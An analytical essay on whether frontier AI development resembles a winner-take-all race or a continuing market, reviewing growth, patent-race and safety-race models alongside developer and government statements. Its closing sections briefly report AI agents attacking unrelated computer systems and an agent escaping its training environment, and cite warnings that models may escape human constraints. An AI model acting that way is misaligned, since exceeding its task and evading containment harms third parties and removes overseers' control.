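An even draw should give about 2,500 self-reinforcing runs, with a positive λx, and 1,500 with a negative one. On those numbers, roughly 78% of the self-reinforcing runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% of the others. Someone who thought there was only a 20% chance that λx is positive would put the overall chance of a hundredfold gap near 20%, not 50%. These figures also depend on the ranges for β and ρ, for which Sytsma acknowledges there is no historical precedent.

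The upper limit for λx is also questionable. Sytsma starts from an estimate by Eth and Davidson that AI software improves by 1.4 log points a year, and supposes that automated research makes it improve four times as fast. If half of that progress matters to the wider economy and the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up to itself, the leader gains

0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53 log points a year

The 0.50 is a fixed amount per year, but the model uses it as a rate at which the gap compounds. Starting from a technology gap of 0.5, adding 0.5 a year for ten years makes the leader's technology about 245 times as productive as the follower's. Compounding at 0.5 over the same period makes it about 10^32 times as productive, which no real economy could achieve. Sytsma notes that if copying grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap would grow very large but remain finite.

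The calculation also supposes that only the leader automates its research, although a follower a few months behind could soon do the same.

Some of the runs that count as divergent involve leads so small that they are hard to call decisive. In 28% of all runs, the leader was pulling away but hadn't reached the hundredfold mark after 20 years, and on average it was only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. A six-month head start of average strength with fast investment makes the leader about 1.6 times as rich before the feedbacks have had much time to act, so many of these leads were probably smaller after 20 years than near the beginning.

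Copying may also be faster than in the simulations. At the fastest rate Sytsma tries, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve, an estimate based largely on how quickly ordinary research loses its value. AI developers have usually caught up in months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month by copying, which would halve the gap in six and a half months. Copying initially supplies 81% of this follower's progress.

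At Gan's rate, the stable-gap case would converge even with plentiful hardware, because the force pushing the blocs apart (0.08) would be weaker than the force pulling them together (0.19). The flywheel case would still diverge, with a push of 0.81 and a pull of 0.25. Gan chose this rate, rather than measuring it, to fit a scenario in which the follower takes a year to catch a leader that has stopped. The comparison still shows how much Sytsma's results depend on a slow follower.

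### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma also simulated a follower that waits until the leader is five times richer and then tries to slow it down. One policy, which Sytsma calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's supply of advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into data centers. Another, ecosystem containment, keeps the leader's AI out of other countries, for example through procurement rules and technical standards. The table shows how often the strongest version of each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

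| Policy | Runs with a self-reinforcing technology gap | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

In self-reinforcing runs where strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. Acting before the leader was five times richer raised the success rate to about 25%. Sytsma concludes that a policy's timing may matter more than its strength. The high success rate in the other runs is based on only about 80 runs.

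The policies fail partly because they are mild. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.50. It therefore stays positive in most self-reinforcing runs, and the model is built so that the leader keeps pulling away when λx is positive. In the simulations, modest disruption comes too late once a leader's research is self-reinforcing. They don't test drastic measures such as sabotage that halts the leader's training runs.

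A follower with a fifth of the leader's wealth may also have little it can withhold from the leader, unless it controls some part of the supply chain that the leader couldn't replace.

### Trade, labor and the limits of growth

Sytsma's blocs don't trade goods or services with each other. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) shows how trade affects a similar feedback, in which AI labor produces income that pays for more AI labor. If growth keeps accelerating, larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. But when countries trade, their growth depends on the size of their combined economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading among themselves.

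A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks a leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

The essay regards the spread of technology to other countries as the strongest objection. American companies with advanced AI would compete to sell it abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. Their AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales. The essay tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a concerted effort to block this spread.

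A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks, spying and copying happen at human speed. If the leader's research speeds up greatly and these don't, they will close less and less of the gap. This is a good argument against assuming that today's rate of diffusion will continue. It is weaker if the follower has capable AI of its own, which could help it figure out how the leader's products work.

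Sytsma's assumption that AGI can replace human labor perfectly also matters for trade. A leader whose AI and robots can do every job needs foreigners much less than one that still depends on foreign miners and machinists. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption and finds that divergence is still possible, although its size and timing change. But the appendix relaxes it only within each bloc, so it omits the most important consequence, which is that a leader who needs foreign workers has to share some of its technology with them.

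Sytsma also assumes that AI remains reliable and under human control. But the runs that end in extreme dominance are mostly those in which AI improves itself fastest, and people seem most likely to lose control of AI when it improves that quickly.

Even a leader that outgrew the rest of the world might not stay ahead indefinitely. Forethought argues that the leader's technology would stop improving once it reached physical limits, and others could then catch up. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to take something that others can't copy. The essay's main example is the sun's energy, of which less than a billionth reaches Earth. A country that used a temporary lead to claim most of the solar system's resources could keep that share after its rivals matched its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources,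 or whether other countries would let it try.

### Would the same thing happen between companies?

The blocs in Sytsma's model each have their own population, investors and infrastructure, whereas the leading American developers all draw on the same ones. Almost every feedback in the model is therefore weaker when the leader is a company rather than a bloc.

Copying is faster between companies. In Zhang and colleagues' data, developers' capability gains faded at a rate corresponding to a λx of roughly −0.9, three times the fastest rate in Sytsma's simulations. With that value, the stable-gap case would converge even with plentiful hardware, at 0.08 against 0.14. The data come from a period when AI did less of the research, so a company whose research had become strongly self-reinforcing might keep its gains for longer.

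A company that is behind can also buy hardware with money from investors, so its spending is less tied to its income. The $141 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has raised is several times the company's revenue so far. But a follower that loses investors' confidence may fall behind faster than its income alone would suggest.

The leader's spending can also help its rivals. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to spending at least $389.9 billion on computing power from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceX owns xAI, so some of what Anthropic spends to stay ahead will help pay for its competitors' research. In Sytsma's equations, by contrast, everything the leader spends on hardware widens its lead.

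Reinvestment can also hurt the leader. According to Kahn, Anthropic's customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June 2026. A company that borrows in expectation of growth it then fails to achieve could lose its lead much faster than a country whose growth only slows.

Learning from users is the feedback that carries over best. Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel (2026), in *When does quality beat data?*, model an established company with a large stock of user data and a newcomer with a better product. Users pay nothing and choose one of the two. The established company gains ground if the benefit users get from its data exceeds a threshold:

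threshold = (newcomer's quality advantage ÷ initial stock of data) + differences in taste × (1 − share of the data's value that lasts)

If the quality advantage is 0.1, the stock of data is 0.5, differences in taste are 1, and half of the data's value lasts from one period to the next, the threshold is 0.7. It rises to 0.9 if the quality advantage doubles or if only 30% of the data's value lasts. Either change makes it easier for the newcomer to win.

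A newcomer below that threshold can start with fewer users and still take the whole market. This differs from Sytsma's model, in which the bloc that starts ahead is always the one that pulls away. It also seems closer to the AI industry, where a developer can release a much better model in any month and usage data from last year's model quickly loses value. Halaburda and colleagues find that if both companies must keep sharing their data, both survive.

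Whether an early lead lasts also depends on the kind of learning behind it. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish between what a company learns from all its users and what it learns about each one. They explain in *Is knowledge power?* that learning about one person makes that person less likely to leave but gives the company no advantage in winning new customers. Personal agents might therefore keep their users for years without increasing their developers' market share. Learning from millions of coding jobs could improve the product for everyone, but rivals can often copy the visible improvements or find similar data elsewhere.

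A company would have an advantage over a country because it can decide on its own to refuse sales that help its rivals, while a government has to restrain many competing firms. Forethought considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the whole world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined, or more than about $400 trillion.

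Suppose a company had $1 trillion of robots and factories and kept its monopoly for another nine months. If its machines could copy themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion by the end. If copying took a year, which is closer to the essay's estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have about $1.7 trillion. Forethought later added that a software intelligence explosion could make the faster rate more plausible. The company would also have to persuade its government not to intervene while it built an industrial base larger than the government's own.

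## How do developers behave in a race for one prize, and how in a continuing market?

Developers choose how much to spend, how fast to go and how carefully to test depending on what they expect to gain by being first. Models of catching up and pulling away mostly treat each side's effort as fixed, but economists have studied these choices with two kinds of model. In patent-race models, the first firm to make a discovery takes a prize, while in step-by-step models, firms earn money continuously and can overtake one another repeatedly.

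### What is a ten-point advantage worth?

Suppose two equal firms compete for a total of 100. In a one-prize race, each has a 50% chance of winning it all. If one firm can raise its chance to 60% by hurrying, then hurrying is worth 0.1 × 100, or 10.

In a continuing market, the same 100 might arrive as 10 a year for ten years, with the firms dividing it by market share. A better product that gains a firm ten points of share for four months, until the rival matches it, is worth 0.1 × 10 × ⅓, or 0.33. The firm in the race would pay thirty times as much to raise its chance of winning by ten points.

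Thirty such rounds fit into ten years, and a firm that gained ten points in each would also earn an extra 10. But in the market, a firm that loses one round can win the next, which is not possible in a race for one prize.

The example also shows how much risk each firm would accept if hurrying could cause an accident that ended both firms' earnings. In the race, a firm gains from hurrying as long as the risk is below 16.7%, because a 60% chance of the prize is worth 60, and 60 × (1 − 0.167) is 50, the value of its chance without hurrying. In the first round of the market, it would be risking about 50 to gain a third of a point, so it should refuse any risk above 0.66%.

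### Races for a patent

In the simplest models of a patent race, firms compete for a prize but none can take the lead. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and several economists after him assumed that a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of making the discovery. A firm that has searched for ten years is then no closer than one that has just started, and all of them compete hard until one succeeds.

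*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which experience raises a firm's chance of success, and finds that a tiny head start is decisive. An invented example shows why. The prize is 100, research costs each firm 10 a year, and a firm's chance of success starts at 2% a year and rises by two percentage points with each year of experience. A firm working alone would, on average, take about eight years to succeed and make a profit of about 21. Two firms that started together and never gave up would each lose about 4 on average, because each would spend about 54 for an even chance at the prize.

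If one firm starts a month before the other, it is the first to reach the point, after about half a year of research, where its prospects are good enough to stay in even against a rival that never quit. The follower would still expect a loss at that point and have to drop out. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower drops out at once, even though its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's.

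This result holds only if the follower cannot leapfrog the leader. If the research has two stages, such as finding a promising idea and then turning it into a product, a lucky follower may finish the first stage before the leader. A follower may also catch up unnoticed if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues find that in these cases nearly equal firms compete hard, and a follower gives up only when it has fallen far enough behind.

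Both conditions hold in AI. The leading developers have passed one another many times, and they keep their newest models to themselves for a while. So several developers could keep competing for years even if there were a single prize at the end.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models a race in which the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds luck. In that model, the leader makes greater efforts than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap between them narrows.

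Another model of a race is an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. Suppose a team's chance of winning a prize of 100 is 40% × its effort ÷ (2 + total effort), and each unit of effort costs it 5. The team breaks even when total effort reaches 6. A second team that pays 6.25 per unit breaks even at 4.4. If both teams care only about winning and will spend until they expect just to break even, the first puts in 6 units and the second stays out. If the first team instead maximizes profit while the second still cares only about winning, the first puts in only 1.3 units and the second enters with 3.1.

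A consolation prize doesn't make such a race less intense. If the team with lower costs also has up to a 40% chance of ending up with a lesser product worth 25, its effort rises from 6 units to 8. With no consolation prize, a tax that took half of the main prize would reduce its effort from 6 units to 2.

### Overtaking step by step

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models firms that sell products while they do research. In the model, a firm that has fallen behind must catch up with the leading technology before it can compete for the lead.

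How hard firms try depends on the profits from leading, being level, and following. Suppose the leader earns 8 a year, the follower earns nothing, and level firms earn 1 each because they undercut each other's prices. A level firm gains 7 a year by pulling ahead, but a follower gains only 1 by catching up, plus the chance to compete for the lead afterward. If level firms competed less fiercely and earned 3 each, pulling ahead would add 5 a year and catching up would add 3.

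Fierce competition gives firms that are level with their rivals a strong reason to innovate, because innovation lets them escape it, but gives followers a weaker one. Aghion and colleagues find that the wish to escape almost always outweighs the followers' discouragement, so competition speeds up growth. They also find that a little imitation nearly always helps, because it keeps firms level more of the time, while too much slows growth. On this account, some distillation might make AI developers work harder, but if followers could copy everything at once, nobody would have much reason to pay for new discoveries.

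In both patent-race and step-by-step models, closely matched rivals try hardest. Either kind of model would therefore predict the fierce competition between Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Safety in a race for AGI

None of these models includes the possibility that the invention itself causes a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts AGI with ordinary research, where safety testing delays a product and the worst outcome is a lost investment and a damaged reputation. With AGI, safety testing may determine whether the result is valuable or ruinous, but developers undervalue waiting because they fear coming second.

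The best-known model of this trade-off comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

score = capability − safety

The risk of disaster depends only on the winning team's safety level, which is the probability that its AI succeeds. If the AI doesn't succeed, it causes a disaster. So if a team with a safety level of 0.7 wins the race, the chance of disaster is 30%.

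Unlike selfless researchers, teams also mind losing. The model measures this as enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
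|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every case in the table, halving the enmity between teams reduces the danger and adding teams increases it. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the top team can be careful and still win only if it is well ahead, because a close second could overtake it by taking slightly more risk. A team that doesn't know where it stands takes a more moderate approach.

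Armstrong and colleagues assume that only one team can win, but the "enmity" in their model is a good measure of how much a team stands to lose if a rival wins. In a continuing market, a rival's success leaves the other firms with customers and another chance, so enmity should be low. With three teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, the model predicts complete safety if enmity is a third or less. This result is rather optimistic because it depends on that ignorance, and a developer that tests its rivals' products every week knows something about their capability.

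The teams in that model get their capability by chance. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

Their strangest result is that beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, a disaster is worth −100 to everybody, and AGI has a 60% chance of causing disaster whoever builds it. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20, and losing to a rival is worth −60. Both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather win than lose to the other. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public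 policy school, that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well try to win.

This result helps explain how a company's leaders can sincerely call for regulation while spending billions on going faster. It also complicates the usual remedy of restricting computing power. Restrictions slow everyone down, but where there are few firms, giving each more resources may make AGI safer, because they can then pursue both speed and safety. A firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too.

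### When the racers are states

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a deliberately neutral model for RAND in which two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated program. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to its normal program while its rival accelerates has only a chance x, less than half, of being first. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

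(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. Accelerating adds 20 percentage points to a country's chance of being first, and being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the gain is 16. If c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If c is 30, neither wants to accelerate against a cautious rival, so mutual caution is stable.

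Mutual acceleration is stable at c = 30 as well. Once one country accelerates, both face the danger, so the other gains nothing by holding back. The two countries therefore need a way to check what each other is doing, as well as agreement on the size of the danger.

The difference between the payoff for finishing first (A) and the payoff for finishing second (B) shows where this contest lies between a race and a market. In a pure winner-take-all race, B is zero. If B is nearly as large as A, even a small danger is enough to make caution stable.

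In a second version, the countries also earn something in each round before AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, so nine rounds come before it on average. If a cautious country earns 1 more per round than one that accelerates alone, caution can be stable with any c above 7. If the country that accelerates earns 1 more, c has to exceed 25. Interim earnings therefore support cooperation only if caution earns more in the meantime, though Abraham and colleagues present them as a possible support for it. Selling AI that is a few months better than the rival's probably earns more than caution.

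### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how much rivalry speeds up AI. It models the period from AI that can automate the engineering of AI models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to research into more capable AI. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

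Computing power doubles every six months, and research gets ten times faster over the period. Danger rises with the AI's capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety researchers learn more. Slower progress gives them more time to learn, but also leaves people living with dangerous AI for longer.

Gan takes the starting point from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When half of all computing power goes to research, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys what all of them stand to gain.

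Each company keeps some value if it survives, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth as much as everything else combined. Here, arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A company one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three are level.

A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls the hurdle:

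hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies this gives

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month

Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, the hurdle is only the discount rate, 0.25%. The difference arises because a company that speeds up considers only its own third of the added danger, and because it takes some of its rivals' chance of the prize, whereas nobody's chance changes when all three speed up together.

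| Situation | Computing power for research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but a head start affects the odds half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Same, but a head start has no effect on the odds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
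| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

One company cutting its research alone achieves much less than the common rule. If it cuts to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the same cut would achieve if every company made it. Rivals don't always slow down in response. For small cuts, Gan finds that they slow down if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps anyway, and speed up if the prize is small.

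More safety research also helps less than one might hope. When every company devotes 25% of its computing power to safety, the three race harder, putting all the other 75% into research, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits, would not slow the race, because it places no limit on speed. Complete openness would slow it, because if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have to consider all the danger its research added.

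### What Gan's result depends on

Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research. The paper then chooses κ, which sets how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, to produce that split rather than measuring it. The assumption therefore requires the prize to have a strong influence on companies in the model.

The payoff also leaves out customers, so a company in the model loses no revenue when it moves computing power from serving them to research. If sales counted, the company would have a reason to keep some of that power for customers, though a better AI system would also attract more of them. The model therefore assumes a race and can't show that there is one. It does show how much a common rule could achieve if its assumptions are right.

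Gan's estimate of how much danger comes from the contest for the prize depends on the method. Removing only the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if companies first have to consider all the danger they add, the contest explains only 39% of the gap. Development is fairly slow when either the contest or companies' failure to consider all that danger is present alone, and half of all computing power goes to research only when both are present. If full-speed development has a 25% chance of catastrophe rather than 75%, the contest's average share across the two methods falls from 65% to 44%.

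If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, impatience and the companies' disregard for the danger to others are enough to push research above half of computing power, even if a head start has no effect on who wins the prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of that chance are 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume full-speed development, so the figure to use in this model should be higher. Still, a company that considers the danger small would hurry with or without a prize, so its haste is weak evidence about whether it expects one winner.

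### Racing without a finish line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that earn profits continuously, with no finish line. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls by a smaller amount when its rival's capability rises, so both gain when they advance together. Safety improves at a steady rate that is slower than the fastest rate at which the firms can improve capability. Whenever the more capable firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

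Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety, and the firms discount future profits by 15% a year. Keeping pace with safety is worth 1 ÷ (0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times this year's profit. If racing leads to disaster at a constant rate of 4% a year, racing forever is worth 1 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10 + 0.04), or about 11 times this year's profit. Both firms are better off racing, although the chance of a disaster within ten years is about one in three.

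In this example, neither firm fears being shut out, and both would race even if they could sign a binding agreement not to. They race because they consider only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would restrain themselves more readily if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

As the risk rises to an intermediate level, restraint becomes stable alongside racing, and what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. At high risk, restraint is still stable but constant racing no longer is. The leader then stops some distance ahead of safety and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. The follower keeps racing until it draws level, because the danger depends on the most capable AI, which is the leader's. So if the follower keeps racing after the leader pauses, that doesn't prove restraint has failed.

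Restraint works here because each firm can see what the other does and respond at once. A firm that speeds up secretly can build a lead before its rival reacts. The longer it can hide new capabilities, the more tempting this is, so AI developers' unreleased models make restraint harder.

A lead raises a developer's relative sales in the existing AI market even more than it raises the odds of winning Gan's prize. On OpenRouter, the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, a year's lead in capability would multiply a model's sales relative to a rival's by about 17. In Gan's contest, a year's lead multiplies the odds of winning by 2.5. The OpenRouter advantage lasts only until the rival catches up, so a developer has to keep hurrying to stay ahead.

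Small risks taken repeatedly also add up. In the market with thirty rounds, a firm would accept at most a 0.66% risk of disaster in the first round. If it took that risk in every round, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years would be 18%, slightly more than the 16.7% it would accept in a one-prize race.

A market is even more like a race if a firm may not survive a bad round. Suppose that failing to get the ten extra points brings a 5% chance that investors leave and the firm loses its remaining 50. Avoiding that risk is worth 2.5, so the round is worth about 2.8 instead of 0.33. The firm now has more than eight times as much reason to hurry, even though the market continues and no firm wins it permanently.

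### Where the predictions differ

Haste therefore can't show which kind of contest AI developers are in. Other behavior could, at least in principle.

| Behavior | One-prize race | Continuing market |
|---|---|---|
| Safety effort | Low when rivals are close, because a little extra risk can win everything | Higher if an accident would end years of profit, but low if the danger seems small or the firm may not survive |
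| Falling behind | Drop out, unless there is a real chance of leapfrogging | Keep going, since catching up brings in money even without the lead |
| Pausing alone | May lose the prize forever | Loses sales until the firm catches up |

How a developer responds to falling behind is probably the most useful of these differences. If only the first to arrive gets anything, a developer a year behind the leader, with no new idea and no hope of overtaking it, has no reason to pay for frontier research. In a continuing market, it might reasonably carry on, selling a cheaper model to customers who don't need the best one. But a developer rarely knows that its position is hopeless. If it believes that one discovery could put it in front, it will keep spending in a race too, and may take bigger risks than the leader because it has less to lose.

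Pausing is harder to interpret. In the two-firm example, a firm that gives up ten points loses 10 in the race and 0.33 in the market, so it needs a much stronger reason to wait in the race. But a large enough danger can justify waiting even there. If a racing firm could avoid a 20% risk of disaster by not hurrying, it should wait, because a 50% chance of the prize without that risk is better than a 60% chance that the risk reduces to 48%.

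## Which view do developers and governments act on?

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that came close to building AGI before it did, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise makes sense only if AI development has a finish line, because a company that expected to compete for customers for decades would have no reason to help a rival finish a better product.

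### What the developers say

It is unclear how much that promise still means. In April 2026, *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), listed five principles but did not repeat the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. But the Charter survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and was still on its website in late June 2026, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise by then. The promise would also be hard to apply, because it covers a project that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, and OpenAI and Anthropic released tied models about a week apart.

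Altman has said that he changed his mind about a single winner. When OpenAI first took money from investors in 2019, it capped their profits at 100 times what they put in. In May 2025 he told staff that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but no longer did now that there were many good AGI companies. This view also suited OpenAI's interests, because removing the cap made it easier to raise money.

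Sam Altman still seems to think one company could win. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that he had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) summarizes them. In the first, an international body inspects AI developers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. In the second, which Altman named after Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, the leading laboratories merge. In the third, named after Yudkowsky, one company gets far enough ahead to stop the others.

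According to two people who knew about the meeting, Altman preferred the international body and opposed a single winner, but said that OpenAI couldn't give up its competitive position while waiting for everyone to agree. Their account fits what he has written. Euronews quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should have. His opposition to a single winner suggests that he thinks one is possible.

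In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman wrote that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power," and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. They also proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and loosen it as safeguards improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If such limits worked, they would make a single winner less likely, because the leader would have to wait at each one while its rivals caught up.

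Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, views competition between companies differently from competition between countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He was worried that AI was speeding up AI research, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. He argued that developers could gain that time by coordinating, without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

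In his second essay, published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Being first clearly matters to him when the rival is China, but he writes about American companies as if several will stay in business for a long time. His "Race to the Top" can work only while there are rivals to imitate a company that adopts a safety practice. Job candidates choose that company because of the practice, and the companies they turned down then adopt it too.

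Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, stated the opposite view most clearly. In April 2025 he told reporters in Washington that competition with China was a "long-term, infinite race." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is harder to classify. In July 2025 he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which sounds like a product that many companies could sell. But two months later he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but being late to superintelligence would be worse.

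### Washington and Beijing

The American government has treated AI development as both a race with one winner and a continuing competition. The White House's AI strategy, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), opens with President Trump's statement that the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." The strategy compares the contest to the space race, which ended. But it also predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards, and a country has to defend that kind of lead every year.

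In 2025, two White House advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, argued for judging who was winning by market share, meaning how much of the world's AI runs on American chips and models. A government that takes this view might sell chips to its rival, because every Nvidia chip sold in China is a sale that a Chinese chipmaker loses, but a government that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the rest forever wouldn't. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds, though he kept Nvidia's newest chips off the Chinese market.

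By September 2026 the White House often talked about superintelligence, but it used the word for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. On the same day, he introduced an AI-powered website for federal services. Under this usage the website counts as superintelligence, so reaching superintelligence can't be what ends the race.

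In his second essay, Amodei also credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline is useful to two countries that both expect to run powerful AI for some time, but it would also make sense for two that are racing and fear an accident.

China has put more emphasis on using AI than on being first to reach a particular level of capability. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, health care, government and other fields. The plan targets adoption of AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, which a country can achieve with models that are months behind the best.

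Some official Chinese writing now contains stronger warnings about AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language about that risk in such an authoritative outlet. In the same month, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation. The *Qiushi* essay accepts that there may be a threshold, but it warns that nobody would control the AI, which is a reason to slow down rather than to get there first.

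Neither the US nor the Chinese government has acted as if it were sure that one winner would gain a permanent advantage. A government that was sure would probably take over its best developers or at least put their models under military guard. It would also give the most promising project first claim on the country's chips. The US government has left AI companies to run themselves, and Chinese developers give away models that a government expecting a decisive contest would surely keep secret. However, governments are slow, and officials who don't expect a permanent winner today might act very differently after one alarming demonstration.

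### Two interruptions

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. According to Constantin, OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost." But an eleven-day response to an emergency is weak evidence of which view OpenAI acts on. A company that expected decades of competition would stop to protect its customers and its reputation, and a company racing for a permanent prize would also stop if it thought that continuing might cause a disaster or lead the government to intervene.

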